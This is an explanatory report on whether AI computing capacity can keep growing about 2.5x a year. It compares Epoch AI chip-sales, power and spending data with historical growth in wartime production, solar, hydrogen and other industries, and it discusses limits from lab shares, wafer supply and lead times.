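# Can AI computing capacity keep growing several-fold a year? Historical industrial growth rates and the case that high returns change them

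## What is growing, in which units, and how fast

Modern artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, which companies buy by the hundred thousand and house in data centres. They use the chips to train models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers by running it over vast amounts of data, or to run finished models for customers, which the industry calls inference. The chips' calculating power is called compute. Since 2024 the compute in newly sold chips has grown about two and a half times a year, a pace that few physical industries have kept up for long. Some analysts infer that growth must soon fall towards the rates of other industries. Others reply that these precedents are a poor guide, because AI promises unusually high returns, relies on few suppliers and uses hardware made in factories.

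Published growth rates for AI hardware range from under 2x to about 5x a year. They differ mostly because some measure chips, while others measure dollars, electrical power, or the calculations in a single training run. Nearly all the figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports.

### New capacity and installed capacity

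A growth factor, g, is the number that multiplies a quantity over one year. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g. A growth factor of 2.5, written as 2.5x a year, gives a doubling time of about nine months, 3.3 gives seven months, and 1.7 gives nearly sixteen.

Analysts add up chips of different speeds by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that dominated sales in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic (calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits) divided by that of an H100. Nvidia's later B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

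New capacity is the compute added in a period, and installed capacity is everything in place at a given date. The two can grow at different rates. Suppose an industry installs 1 unit in its first year and 6 in its second, and then multiplies its additions by 2.5 every year, adding 15, 37.5 and 94. The installed total is 1, 7, 22, 59.5 and then 153 units. In the last three years, new capacity has grown 2.5x a year, while the installed total has grown 3.1x, then 2.7x, then 2.6x. The installed total grows faster because the jump from 1 to 6 left it small relative to later additions, but its growth rate falls towards 2.5x. If additions then stayed at 94, the installed total would still grow 1.6x in the following year.

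The real figures roughly fit this pattern. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 while new capacity grew 2.7x. According to the latest figure on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, dated 18 November 2026, the 8-bit capacity of all chips sold to date grew 2.6x between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The drop from 3x to 2.6x need not mean a slowdown, because growth in the total would have fallen by about that much anyway as the effect of the 2023 surge faded.

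Epoch AI counts chips sold, some of which may not yet be in use. You's estimate of cumulative sales through the end of 2025 is roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to service, about 16 million of those were running by then; if they take two, about 12 million were. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. This matters little for now, because when the total grows 2.5x a year, the latest year's additions make up about three fifths of all chips ever installed.

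### The measured rates

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) is the main source on large installations before the current boom. According to Heffernan's summary in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, the performance of the leading machines grew about 2.5x a year, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both rising about 1.6x. Energy efficiency improved only 1.34x a year, which implies that the machines' demand for electricity grew about 1.9x. Epoch AI reports that their purchase cost doubled every 13 months, which is also about 1.9x a year.

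| What is growing | Growth factor per year | Period | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity | about 6x, then about 2.5x | 2023, then since 2024 | Compute of the chips sold in each quarter | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Installed capacity | about 3x | 2025 | Compute of all chips sold to date | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Installed capacity, latest | 2.6x | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | The same | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
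| Training compute of notable models | 4x to 5x | since 2010 | Calculations used to train one model | Pilz and colleagues |
| Leading supercomputers: performance | 2.5x | since 2019 | Peak speed of the top machines | Epoch AI |
| Leading supercomputers: chips | 1.6x | since 2019 | Chips per machine | Heffernan, from Pilz and colleagues |
| Leading supercomputers: power and cost | about 1.9x each | since 2019 | Electricity demand; purchase price of hardware | Heffernan; Epoch AI |
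| Hyperscaler capex | about 1.7x | recent years, to 2026 | All long-lived assets, AI or otherwise | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Compute spending of OpenAI and Anthropic | 3x and 4x | to 2026 | Mostly rent that the two companies pay to cloud firms | Epoch AI, November 2026 |

(Hyperscalers are the few companies that own the largest fleets of data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Capex, short for capital expenditure, is their spending on long-lived assets.)

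An Epoch AI page with data from January 2026 gives a growth rate of 3.3x a year (90% confidence interval 2.7x to 4.1x), compared with 2.5x in the table. The page describes this as growth in total available capacity, but the rate comes from fitting a single exponential curve to quarterly sales, so it measures growth in new capacity. It is higher than the later figure in the table mainly because the fit starts in 2022 and so includes the year after ChatGPT's release. The page's estimates by chip add up to about 91,000 H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2022 and about 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, almost six times as many. The H100 itself supplied nearly nine tenths of the increase. The fitted curve spreads this one jump over four years. The data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin only in 2024, so adding them also counts as growth, but this effect is smaller, since Epoch estimates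 that these makers accounted for under a tenth of production at that point.

A rate of 2.5x a year is the better starting point for judging whether growth can last, because it excludes the demand shock. The leading supercomputers had already been growing at that rate since 2019, and an older Epoch AI estimate puts growth in the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips at 2.3x a year from 2019.

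It is harder to say whether growth will stay at 2.5x or keep slowing. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. More recently, Broadcom, which supplies Google's in-house AI chips (TPUs), shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of compute in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. That points away from a slowdown, but it covers only one supplier and one quarter, so it does not establish a trend.

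Training compute has grown faster than any measure of hardware supply because training runs have also become longer. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable of their day) has grown 5x a year since 2020, with an interval of 4x to 6x. An Epoch breakdown that Heffernan cites, for frontier models since 2018, attributes 1.7x a year to more chips, 1.5x to longer training runs and 1.4x to faster chips. These multiply to about 3.6x, which is less than the 5x estimate. Longer runs require no extra hardware, but a company that wants a new model every year cannot keep lengthening its runs by half each time. Without longer runs, growth would be 1.7 × 1.4, or about 2.4x a year, which is close to the growth of new capacity.

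Individual companies and sites can also outgrow the total by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's data-centre power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its compute grew about 4x a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only about 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they still had room to increase their share. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Most of that is rent on machines already included in cloud companies' capex, so adding the two would count the same hardware twice. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. By its count, the record for power in one data centre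 has doubled every ten months, or 2.3x a year. Both records reflect how far builders have concentrated their chips and don't measure world output.

The H100-equivalent is a debatable choice of unit. Epoch's November 2026 analysis also estimated how many requests the world's chips could serve at once when models work as agents, doing long tasks with a lot of text held in memory. By that measure capacity grew 4.6x in a year, against 2.6x for 8-bit speed. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the details. The agent measure depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw arithmetic. By this measure a GB300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025, has eight times the capacity of an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. These figures are modelled, and in a check on one actual AI model, the GB300 delivered about half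 of what Epoch had calculated. Epoch also expects the next generation to bring a gain of only about 2.2x per chip. This unit is probably better for estimating how much AI the world can run, but it is less suitable for comparing AI with shipyards or railways, because so much of the growth comes from how well each chip fits one kind of work.

### Spending times price-performance

New compute equals the money spent on chips multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys. The growth factors multiply in the same way:

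growth of new compute = growth of spending × growth of price-performance

Growth in computing capacity is usually estimated from hyperscaler capex, which is rising about 70% a year, and price-performance, which has improved about 30% a year over the long run. Epoch AI uses both figures, which together give 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2x a year, though Epoch itself says "something like 2-3×". New capacity grew 2.7x in 2025, so the two figures leave a factor of about 1.2 unexplained. Comparing 2.2x with the tripling of the installed stock overstates the gap, because each year's spending buys only that year's additions.

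Price-performance accounts for most of the missing factor. In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the average dollar spent on AI chips had bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with an interval of 36% to 66%. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5x, which matches the trend since 2024 almost exactly. The match is somewhat misleading, because the improvement was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chips bought in 2025 delivered on average 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

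The 49% and the 91% are for bit-operations, which multiply a chip's speed by the width of the numbers it works on. Epoch's prices and ratios together imply that a GB300 equals nearly four H100s on this measure, but only two and a half on the 8-bit count. Price-performance on the 8-bit count can be worked out from spending instead. In the same Epoch data, spending on chips rose 1.6x in constant dollars, from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2.7x growth of new capacity by that rise gives about 1.7x for price-performance. That is a gain of roughly 65% in one year, far above the long-run 30% and enough to close the gap by itself.

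A different explanation applies to 2024, when chips took a larger share of capex. Chip spending roughly tripled that year, from $39 billion, while hyperscaler capex grew at about its usual 70%. Nvidia's reported revenue from computing products also rose, from $38.9 billion to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chips' share of capex cannot exceed 100%, and servers already account for 60% of the lifetime cost of a large AI data centre in Epoch AI's breakdown.

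Two other common explanations account for less of the difference. First, hyperscaler capex leaves out buyers such as xAI, smaller cloud firms and Chinese companies, but including them should lower the growth of spending, because their compute grew more slowly. Epoch AI reports that five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Second, some spending comes before the capacity it buys. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that part of the nearly $700 billion of hyperscaler capex expected for 2026 goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity, and to maintenance. A delay between payment and delivery makes capacity arrive later, but it changes the growth factor only when spending growth is speeding up or slowing down.

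Compute per dollar could rise without any advance in technology if buyers moved towards chips with lower markups. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e provides about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, largely because Google pays close to production cost while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's margin. This difference had little effect in 2025, since the v6e accounted for under $2 billion of the $60 billion spent on AI chips in the last quarter.

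The split also affects which AI figure to compare with the growth of older industries. Adding up the chip-by-chip estimates in Epoch AI's sales data for the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 shows that the compute sold grew 2.9x. The chips' power draw grew about 2x, from roughly 1.1 to 2.1 gigawatts. Spending on them, from the August price data, grew 1.6x. The number of chips grew only 1.2x, from about 2.3 million to 2.7 million. This last figure understates the physical effort, because a Blackwell chip joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. Epoch also calls parts of its Amazon estimates speculative. Even so, what factories, power companies and investors had to supply grew by 2x or less that year, and better chips account for the rest of the growth in compute. Historians usually measure past industries in tonnes, kilometres or dollars, and the nearest counterparts for AI are power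 and spending.

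## How fast industries have grown in the past

Sceptics often argue that no heavy industry has sustained several-fold annual growth for long. Whether that is true depends on what the terms mean. Here, heavy industry means making bulky or costly physical goods, such as ships, tanks and industrial chemicals, and building power plants and data centres. "Several-fold" means at least 2.5x a year, because new AI compute has recently grown at that rate. "Long" means five years or more, since the disagreement is about growth through 2030. An industry that grows 2.5x a year for five years becomes almost a hundred times larger.

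### The fastest cases

Most of the available figures come from researchers who were looking for cases of fast growth. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, compares growth before and after six wartime surges in demand. In 2024, Epoch AI compared AI's growth with the peak growth of mobile phones, solar power and genome sequencing. *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) draws on eleven of the fastest-growing technologies since 1938 to assess how quickly a new energy industry might expand. *Can 'green hydrogen' grow fast enough for 1.5C?* (2023), an article by the same researchers for Carbon Brief, gives solar capacity over a longer period.

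| Case | Growth factor per year | Years sustained | Starting size | Who paid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65x (about 1x before) | 4 | Near zero | US government | Denain and Rivière |
| US tanks, Second World War | 4.47x (2.57x before) | Under 5 | Small peacetime output | US government | Denain and Rivière |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8x (1.25x before) | Under 5 | Small, young industry | US government | Denain and Rivière |
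| Liberty ships (US wartime cargo vessels) | Above 2x | Peak rate only | Zero | US government | Odenweller and colleagues |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91x (1.32x before) | Under 5 | Already large | Soviet state | Denain and Rivière |
| US and EU artillery shells | 1.7x (about 1x before) | Since 2022 | Established industry | Governments | Denain and Rivière |
| Human genome sequencing | 3.3x | 7 (2008–2015) | Very small | Research funders and companies | Epoch AI |
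| Mobile phones | 2x | 7 (1980–1987) | Near zero | Private buyers | Epoch AI |
| Smartphones | Below 2x | Peak rate only | Near zero | Private buyers | Odenweller and colleagues |
| French nuclear power | Below 2x | Peak rate only | A few reactors | State-owned utility | Odenweller and colleagues |
| US shale gas | Below 2x | Peak rate only | Small | Private companies | Odenweller and colleagues |
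| Solar power, fastest period | 1.5x | 9 (2001–2010) | Under about 1 GW | Buyers with public subsidies | Epoch AI |
| Solar power, longer period | 1.44x | 17 (2000–2017) | About 0.6 GW | Buyers with public subsidies | Carbon Brief |
| North American data centres | 1.2x | 4 (2019–2023) | About 17 GW | Private companies | Epoch AI |

Synthetic rubber, tanks and fighter planes are the only physical products in the table known to have grown more than 2.5x a year, though Liberty ships may have too. The US government paid for all of them, and none kept up its pace for five years.

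Genome sequencing did grow several-fold a year, rising 3.3x a year for seven years, or more than 4,000-fold in total. The cost of reading a genome fell steeply in those years, so laboratories could do far more sequencing for the same money, without buying 4,000 times as many machines. Mobile phones doubled every year for seven years, a 128-fold rise, but they started from almost nothing and are not a heavy industry.

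Carbon Brief describes even a yearly doubling as unprecedented among energy technologies. In its wider set of eleven cases of fast growth, only US production in the Second World War exceeded 2x a year at its peak. (COVID-19 vaccinations spread faster still, but were left out as too different from the rest.) French nuclear power, China's high-speed railways, internet host computers and smartphones all grew less than 2x a year even at their fastest. The average peak rate in the set was 126% a year, or 2.26x, but this is a poor guide to a typical case because a few wartime programmes pull it above every peacetime one.

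The wartime rates in that set probably also overstate how fast output grew. Odenweller and colleagues measured nearly all their cases as running totals, which inflates early growth, as it did for installed AI capacity. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each case and used the curve's early growth rate, which the industry may have sustained only briefly.

### What a demand shock adds

A demand shock is a sudden, large rise in how much buyers want. To measure its effect, Denain and Rivière divide the annual growth factor after each shock by the one before it. For US fighter planes the ratio is 2.8 ÷ 1.25, or 2.2. Output relative to the old trend therefore multiplied by 2.2 with each year of war, and three such years would leave it about eleven times as large as the trend would have. The ratio is about 1.7 for US tanks and for artillery shells, and 1.4 for Soviet tanks. These four cases span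 the full range that Denain and Rivière give for the most comparable shocks, 1.4 to 2.2.

The other two cases fall outside that range. Synthetic rubber has a ratio of 4.65, but the United States produced almost none at first, and building the industry still took four years. For first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, the ratio is only 1.2, from 1.11x a year to 1.32x. The 1.32x rate is hard to reconcile with the same report's account of production growing from artisan workshops to over 2 million drones a year. It is close to the 1.29x implied by the report's doubling time for drones of all kinds, so it may describe the wider market.

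AI has already been through a shock of this sort. Growth jumped to about 6x in 2023 from earlier rates of 2.3x to 2.5x. That is a ratio of about 2.5, slightly above the wartime range, although the earlier rates describe somewhat different quantities. AI growth was back to about 2.5x within a year, whereas growth in the wartime cases stayed high for several years. Anyone who multiplies today's 2.5x by 1.4 to 2.2, to get growth of 3.5x to 5.5x, is assuming a second shock after the one that followed ChatGPT.

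Denain and Rivière are unsure whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots, and their reasons also apply to AI. A technology that could do a large share of human work might attract far more money than any of these war programmes. But private buyers of AI chips can't order factories to switch production the way a wartime government can order a car factory to make tanks.

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) explains one of these expansions, that of American aircraft production in World War II. After the fall of France in 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft over the course of the war. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. American factories made about 100,000 in 1944 alone.

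Most of the contracts reimbursed a manufacturer's audited costs and added a fixed fee per aircraft, so the government carried much of the risk of building too much. The law also capped markups, at 4% by the end of the war, and most manufacturers earned lower margins than in peacetime. Their output grew mainly because the government guaranteed payment, not because profits were high.

The US economy was close to full employment by late 1941, so the aircraft factories were already busy when the largest orders arrived. Ilzetzki tested whether demand itself made them more productive. The military sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest, so simply comparing plants with more and fewer orders would mislead. He instead estimated the effect of demand using the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants, which depended mostly on whether commanders wanted more bombers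 or more fighters. Each additional 1% of demand raised productivity at the average plant by about a third of a percent. The gain over the following year was 60% to 100% larger at plants that had been running closest to capacity. Those plants were more likely to replace near-handmade production with production lines, and they passed about a tenth of their working hours to subcontractors within six months of a rise in demand.

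The aircraft programme is good evidence that experts can underestimate how much a busy industry can produce. It applies less well to industries that have already made the easy improvements, because aircraft makers in 1940 still built mostly to order, and switching to standard models and production lines gave them gains they could not repeat every year. Aircraft procurement also peaked in 1943, two years before the war ended. The programme therefore does not show whether an industry can grow this fast for longer, even with an almost unlimited budget.

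### Hydrogen as a test case

Green hydrogen comes from electrolysers, machines that split water using renewable electricity. The world had only about 0.6 GW of electrolyser capacity in 2021, and scenarios that meet the Paris climate goals need 6,000 to 8,000 times as much by 2050. Odenweller and colleagues asked what would happen if electrolysers grew as fast as wind and solar power had. They used a version of the logistic curve, the S-shaped path that many new technologies follow:

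capacity next year = C + b × C × (1 − C ÷ M)

Here C is this year's capacity, b is the growth rate while the industry is small, and M is the market that buyers and policies will support. When C is tiny compared with M, the bracket is close to 1 and capacity grows at nearly the full rate b. When C reaches half of M, the growth rate is half of b. Most versions of the model keep M fixed. Odenweller and colleagues let it rise over time because buyers, pipelines and subsidies for hydrogen have to appear along with the supply. Their worldwide M reaches 254 GW in 2030 and 3,600 GW in 2050, and they assume investors act on it five years ahead.

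They estimated the growth rate, b, from seven-year periods of wind and solar growth between 1995 and 2010, when both industries were growing fastest. The mean was 39% a year worldwide and 50% in the European Union. They then ran the model 10,000 times with different growth rates and different starting capacities for 2023.

At these rates, electrolysers stay scarce for a long time. Starting from the mean 2023 capacity of 3.5 GW, seven years of 39% growth gives only about 35 GW in 2030, even before the term in brackets slows growth. The European Union would have a 0.2% chance of reaching its 100 GW target by then. With the faster set of growth rates, which includes the wartime programmes, the chance rises to 49%. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on which past cases the forecaster treats as comparable, as do forecasts for AI.

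Events have since turned out worse than the slower version. Odenweller and Ueckerdt, in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, tracked 190 projects that developers had scheduled for 2023. The new capacity planned for that year was 4.3 GW in 2021, 2.6 GW in 2022 and 1.0 GW in 2023. Only 0.3 GW started on time, 7% of the 2021 figure. Even of the capacity that in 2022 already had a final investment decision or was under construction, only 8% finished on schedule.

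Initial announcements implied that total capacity would rise from 2.8 GW in 2022 to 7.1 GW in 2023, a 2.5-fold increase. Actual capacity rose from 0.62 GW to an estimated 0.92 GW, a 1.5-fold increase. That is close to the historical growth rate of solar power, but from a much lower starting level than expected. Even the lowest 2023 starting capacity in the 2022 model, which already discounted most announcements, was 1.02 GW.

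The shortfall is a reason not to treat announced data centres as future capacity. It is less useful as evidence of how fast factories and builders can work, because weak demand was a large part of the problem. Odenweller and Ueckerdt point to rising equipment and financing costs, a lack of customers willing to sign purchase agreements, and governments that were slow to implement support policies. AI companies, by contrast, already pay billions of dollars a quarter for compute.

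The same caution applies to the solar figures. Odenweller and colleagues note that growth rates for a technology that cannot yet compete on price mainly reflect past policy support. Solar power grew 1.5x a year with the subsidies governments provided, and it might have grown faster with larger ones. Past growth rates therefore depended on demand as well as on how fast producers could expand.

### Growth that turns linear

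Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, researchers at the oil company Shell, proposed a more general rule in *No quick switch to low-carbon energy* (2009). They argued that a new energy source grows about tenfold per decade, or 1.26x a year, until it supplies around 1% of the world's energy. Growth then becomes roughly linear, with the industry adding a similar amount each year until the source settles at its market share. Their historical cases included oil, nuclear power and natural gas.

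Solar power has since departed from both parts of the rule. By Carbon Brief's figures, solar capacity rose from roughly 0.6 GW in 2000 to 300 GW in 2017, about 500-fold. At tenfold per decade, it would have grown 50-fold. Solar passed 1% of world energy around 2019, depending on the method of counting, but its growth did not then become linear. The world added more solar capacity in 2024 than it had installed by the end of 2017.

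Even so, a weaker form of the rule holds. Solar's growth factor fell as the industry grew, although its yearly additions kept rising. Growth of 1.5x a year from 0.6 GW implies about 35 GW in 2010, and getting from there to 300 GW in 2017 takes only about 1.36x a year. *Growth dynamics of energy technologies*, a working paper on past energy transitions, finds that how much a technology's capacity grows is consistently related to how long the growth takes. The relation holds for old and new technologies, and for those that use energy and those that supply it.

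Both rules come from energy, where a new source usually has to displace an old one that still works. AI chips mostly provide a service that did not exist before, so the 1% threshold has no obvious equivalent. More generally, solar shows that an industry's percentage growth rate can fall considerably without growth coming close to stopping.

### AI by the measures of older industries

Like tanks or tonnes of rubber, AI hardware can be measured without counting improvements in quality. The chip-by-chip estimates in Epoch AI's sales data make it possible to follow the number of chips, their power draw and the spending on them from 2022, alongside compute:

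| What is growing | Q3 2022 to Q3 2023 | Q3 2023 to Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 1.8x | 2.5x | 1.2x | about 1.7x |
| Power draw of those chips | 2.8x | 2.7x | about 2x | about 2.4x |
| Spending on them | 3.4x | 2.5x | 1.6x | about 2.4x |
| Compute of those chips | 4.6x | 2.6x | 2.9x | about 3.3x |

The first column includes only Nvidia, the second adds Google, and the third covers all five large makers. Spending in the first two columns is based on a constant price for each type of chip, such as $25,000 for an H100, while spending in the third is based on Epoch's later price estimates. These differences make the averages approximate, but the average for compute matches the 3.3x a year that Epoch's fitted curve gives for nearly the same period.

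These figures show that better chips account for only part of the rapid growth in AI compute. In the year to the third quarter of 2024, when buyers were still mostly buying the H100, chips, power and spending each grew at least 2.5x. Over the three years, power and spending grew about 2.4x a year, faster than any peacetime heavy industry in the historical table and not far behind US fighter planes.

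Physical growth has slowed a lot, however. Spending growth fell from 3.4x a year to 2.5x and then to 1.6x, which is close to the recent growth rate for artillery shells and to solar's in its best decade. But the 1.6x year is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown because it coincided with the move to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Broadcom's surge in the third quarter of 2026 was also partly physical, since it shipped about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI.

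### Small beginnings and famous successes

Fast growth is much easier from a small base. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. They estimate that it made about 570,000 robotic arms, with production doubling every eight years. Robotic arms are also an older product with a settled market, so size explains only part of the difference in growth rates.

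AI has largely lost the advantage of growing from a small base. The Nvidia chips sold in the third quarter of 2022 drew about 90 megawatts. Three years later, the chips sold across the industry in one quarter drew more than twenty times as much. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would draw about 30 gigawatts at full power. The estimate multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. Thirty gigawatts is about equal to New York State's peak demand, and close to the size at which solar's growth fell below 1.4x a year.

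The comparison with solar is loose, since one figure is electricity demand and the other is generating capacity. Wartime aircraft production also shows that an industry can become very large before its growth stops. Ilzetzki puts peak aircraft procurement at 10% of pre-war US GDP. Analysts expected the hyperscalers to invest roughly $700 billion in 2026, which is a little over 2% of US GDP today. If that spending grew 1.7x a year, it would reach the wartime share in slightly less than three years. The aircraft case provides no evidence that private investors would spend that much without a government guarantee.

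These lists are also biased toward successes. They include Liberty ships because the shipyards delivered them, while industries that failed to expand are mostly forgotten. This bias helps in testing whether heavy industry has ever sustained growth of 2.5x, because if the most famous successes did not manage it, obscure ones probably did not either, except perhaps from a very small base.

The same selection makes estimates of AI's chances too optimistic, because the range of 1.4 to 2.2 comes from industries that responded well to a surge in orders. Electrolysers help correct for this, because researchers were tracking them before anyone knew how they would turn out. AI is also a selected case. People ask whether its growth can last because it has been unusually fast, and unusually fast growth tends to fall back towards the average even without a particular obstacle.

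The sceptics' claim holds under the definitions used here. None of these heavy industries increased its physical output 2.5x a year for five years, and the few that reached that pace at all did so in wartime, with a government paying. AI's electrical power and spending have grown at close to that rate, but for only three years. The claim about heavy industry would still hold if "several-fold" meant 2x.

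Better chips add to whatever growth the physical industry achieves, so the claim does not carry over directly to compute. If growth in spending on AI chips slowed to 1.5x a year, the rate that solar power held for nine years, new compute would still grow about 2x a year with price-performance improving at its long-run rate of 30% a year. It would grow about 2.2x a year at the 49% improvement rate that Epoch has measured since 2023. Compute growth would have to fall well below 2x a year before AI was expanding more slowly than the fastest-growing peacetime energy industry.

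## The case that AI compute growth must slow

The historical record shows that heavy industries have not kept growing 2.5x a year, but it does not explain why AI should follow them. The case for a ceiling depends on that explanation. A leading AI company's compute grows for three reasons, and their effects roughly multiply:

growth of a company's compute = growth of its share × growth of world spending × growth of price-performance

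A share cannot pass 100%, and spending cannot outgrow the available money for long. Spending also takes longer to turn into capacity as projects get larger. If share and spending both stopped growing, better chips alone would increase capacity by 1.3x to 1.5x a year.

### Growth by taking a larger share

Josh You, writing for Epoch AI, gives a simple example. Two laboratories together use 20% of the world's AI compute. They quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world total triples. After t years their share is

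20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

which comes to about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. (You rounds these to 40% and 80%.) Some seven months later the share would pass 100%. The laboratories' growth therefore has to fall from 4x to 3x within six years, even if the rest of the industry never slows.

Newer figures shorten that period. If the world total grows 2.6x a year, its latest measured rate, the two laboratories' share would reach 59% after two and a half years and 100% in less than four. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had 1.2 million, together about 18% of the roughly 16 million then in service. With Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI (now SpaceXAI) included, the total was 6.1 million, or 38%. If the joint share of all five grew by a third each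 year, it would reach 100% in about three and a half years. These estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be between 1.0 and 2.5 million.

In practice the laboratories' joint share would have to stop growing well before 100%. Meta and Google use many of their chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people, a profitable business they have no reason to give up. Cloud companies have also committed much of their capacity in long contracts. To get more compute in 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That deal moved compute from one leading laboratory to another, so it did not raise the laboratories' joint share. You also reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

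Once a laboratory's share of the industry's compute stops rising, its compute can keep growing 4x a year only if the whole industry's does too. With price-performance improving 1.3x to 1.5x a year, world spending on AI compute would have to grow roughly 3x a year. You thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even without that, he does not expect progress to stop, because flat spending would still add to total installed compute for years.

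A laboratory can also shift compute from serving customers to training models. In 2025 Epoch AI expected this to keep the largest training runs growing 5x a year for another year or two, even if total compute grew more slowly. Anthropic has less left to shift. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), at least 66% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, so moving the rest there would increase that compute by a factor of 1.5 at most. Laboratories may also be able to shift compute from experiments to final training runs, because experiments used more compute than final training runs at OpenAI in 2024.

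Chip factories offer a similar one-off gain. Manufacturers make AI chips from leading-edge wafers, silicon discs processed with the most advanced technology, and use the same kind of wafer for phone and laptop chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers took only about 12% of the world's advanced processor output in 2025. AI chip production could therefore grow for a while without new factories by displacing phone chips.

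That room is shrinking fast on N3, the TSMC process that most new AI chips now use. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. (The 12% figure covers a wider group of processes, so it isn't directly comparable.) The rise from 60% to 86% would by itself multiply AI's supply of N3 chips by about 1.4 in one year. Taking the remaining 14% could multiply it by at most another 1.16.

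Diverting wafers from phones would also add fewer AI chips than one might expect. By the same estimates, a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would yield about 0.7 million extra Nvidia Rubin chips, while suppliers sold about 2.7 million AI chips of all types in the third quarter of 2025 alone. AI chips will later move to TSMC's next process, N2, and can displace phones there too. The gain can therefore recur, but it will be proportionally smaller each time as the AI industry grows.

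AI compute can, however, keep growing fast after AI chips take nearly all the supply of a component. In 2025 they already took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory placed next to a processor, and a similar share of advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory in one unit. Packaging capacity still grew about 1.9x that year, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000, after growing about 2.6x the year before. Once there is little left to take from other users, growth depends on how much new capacity suppliers choose to build.

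### Longer lead times

A project's lead time runs from the decision to build something to its first use. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that lead times lengthen as a laboratory's compute grows, and that this would soon slow the growth itself. Its estimates run from renting a few chips to building a new fab, as the industry calls a chip factory:

| What the laboratory needs | Its total investment in compute | Lead time | Example |
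|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero | Google Cloud takes reservations hours or days ahead |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months | Meta added 10,000 chips to a research cluster in 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | xAI built Colossus in 122 days, far faster than usual |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Meta expects its Hyperion site to take 4–5 years |
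| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years | Chipmaking machines take 12–18 months to arrive |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years | TSMC's Arizona fab takes about 3 years to construct |

The second column gives the scale of investment at which each need arises, not the price of the item. A new fab is listed at $300 billion because Epoch thinks laboratories investing that much may need more chips than existing fabs can make.

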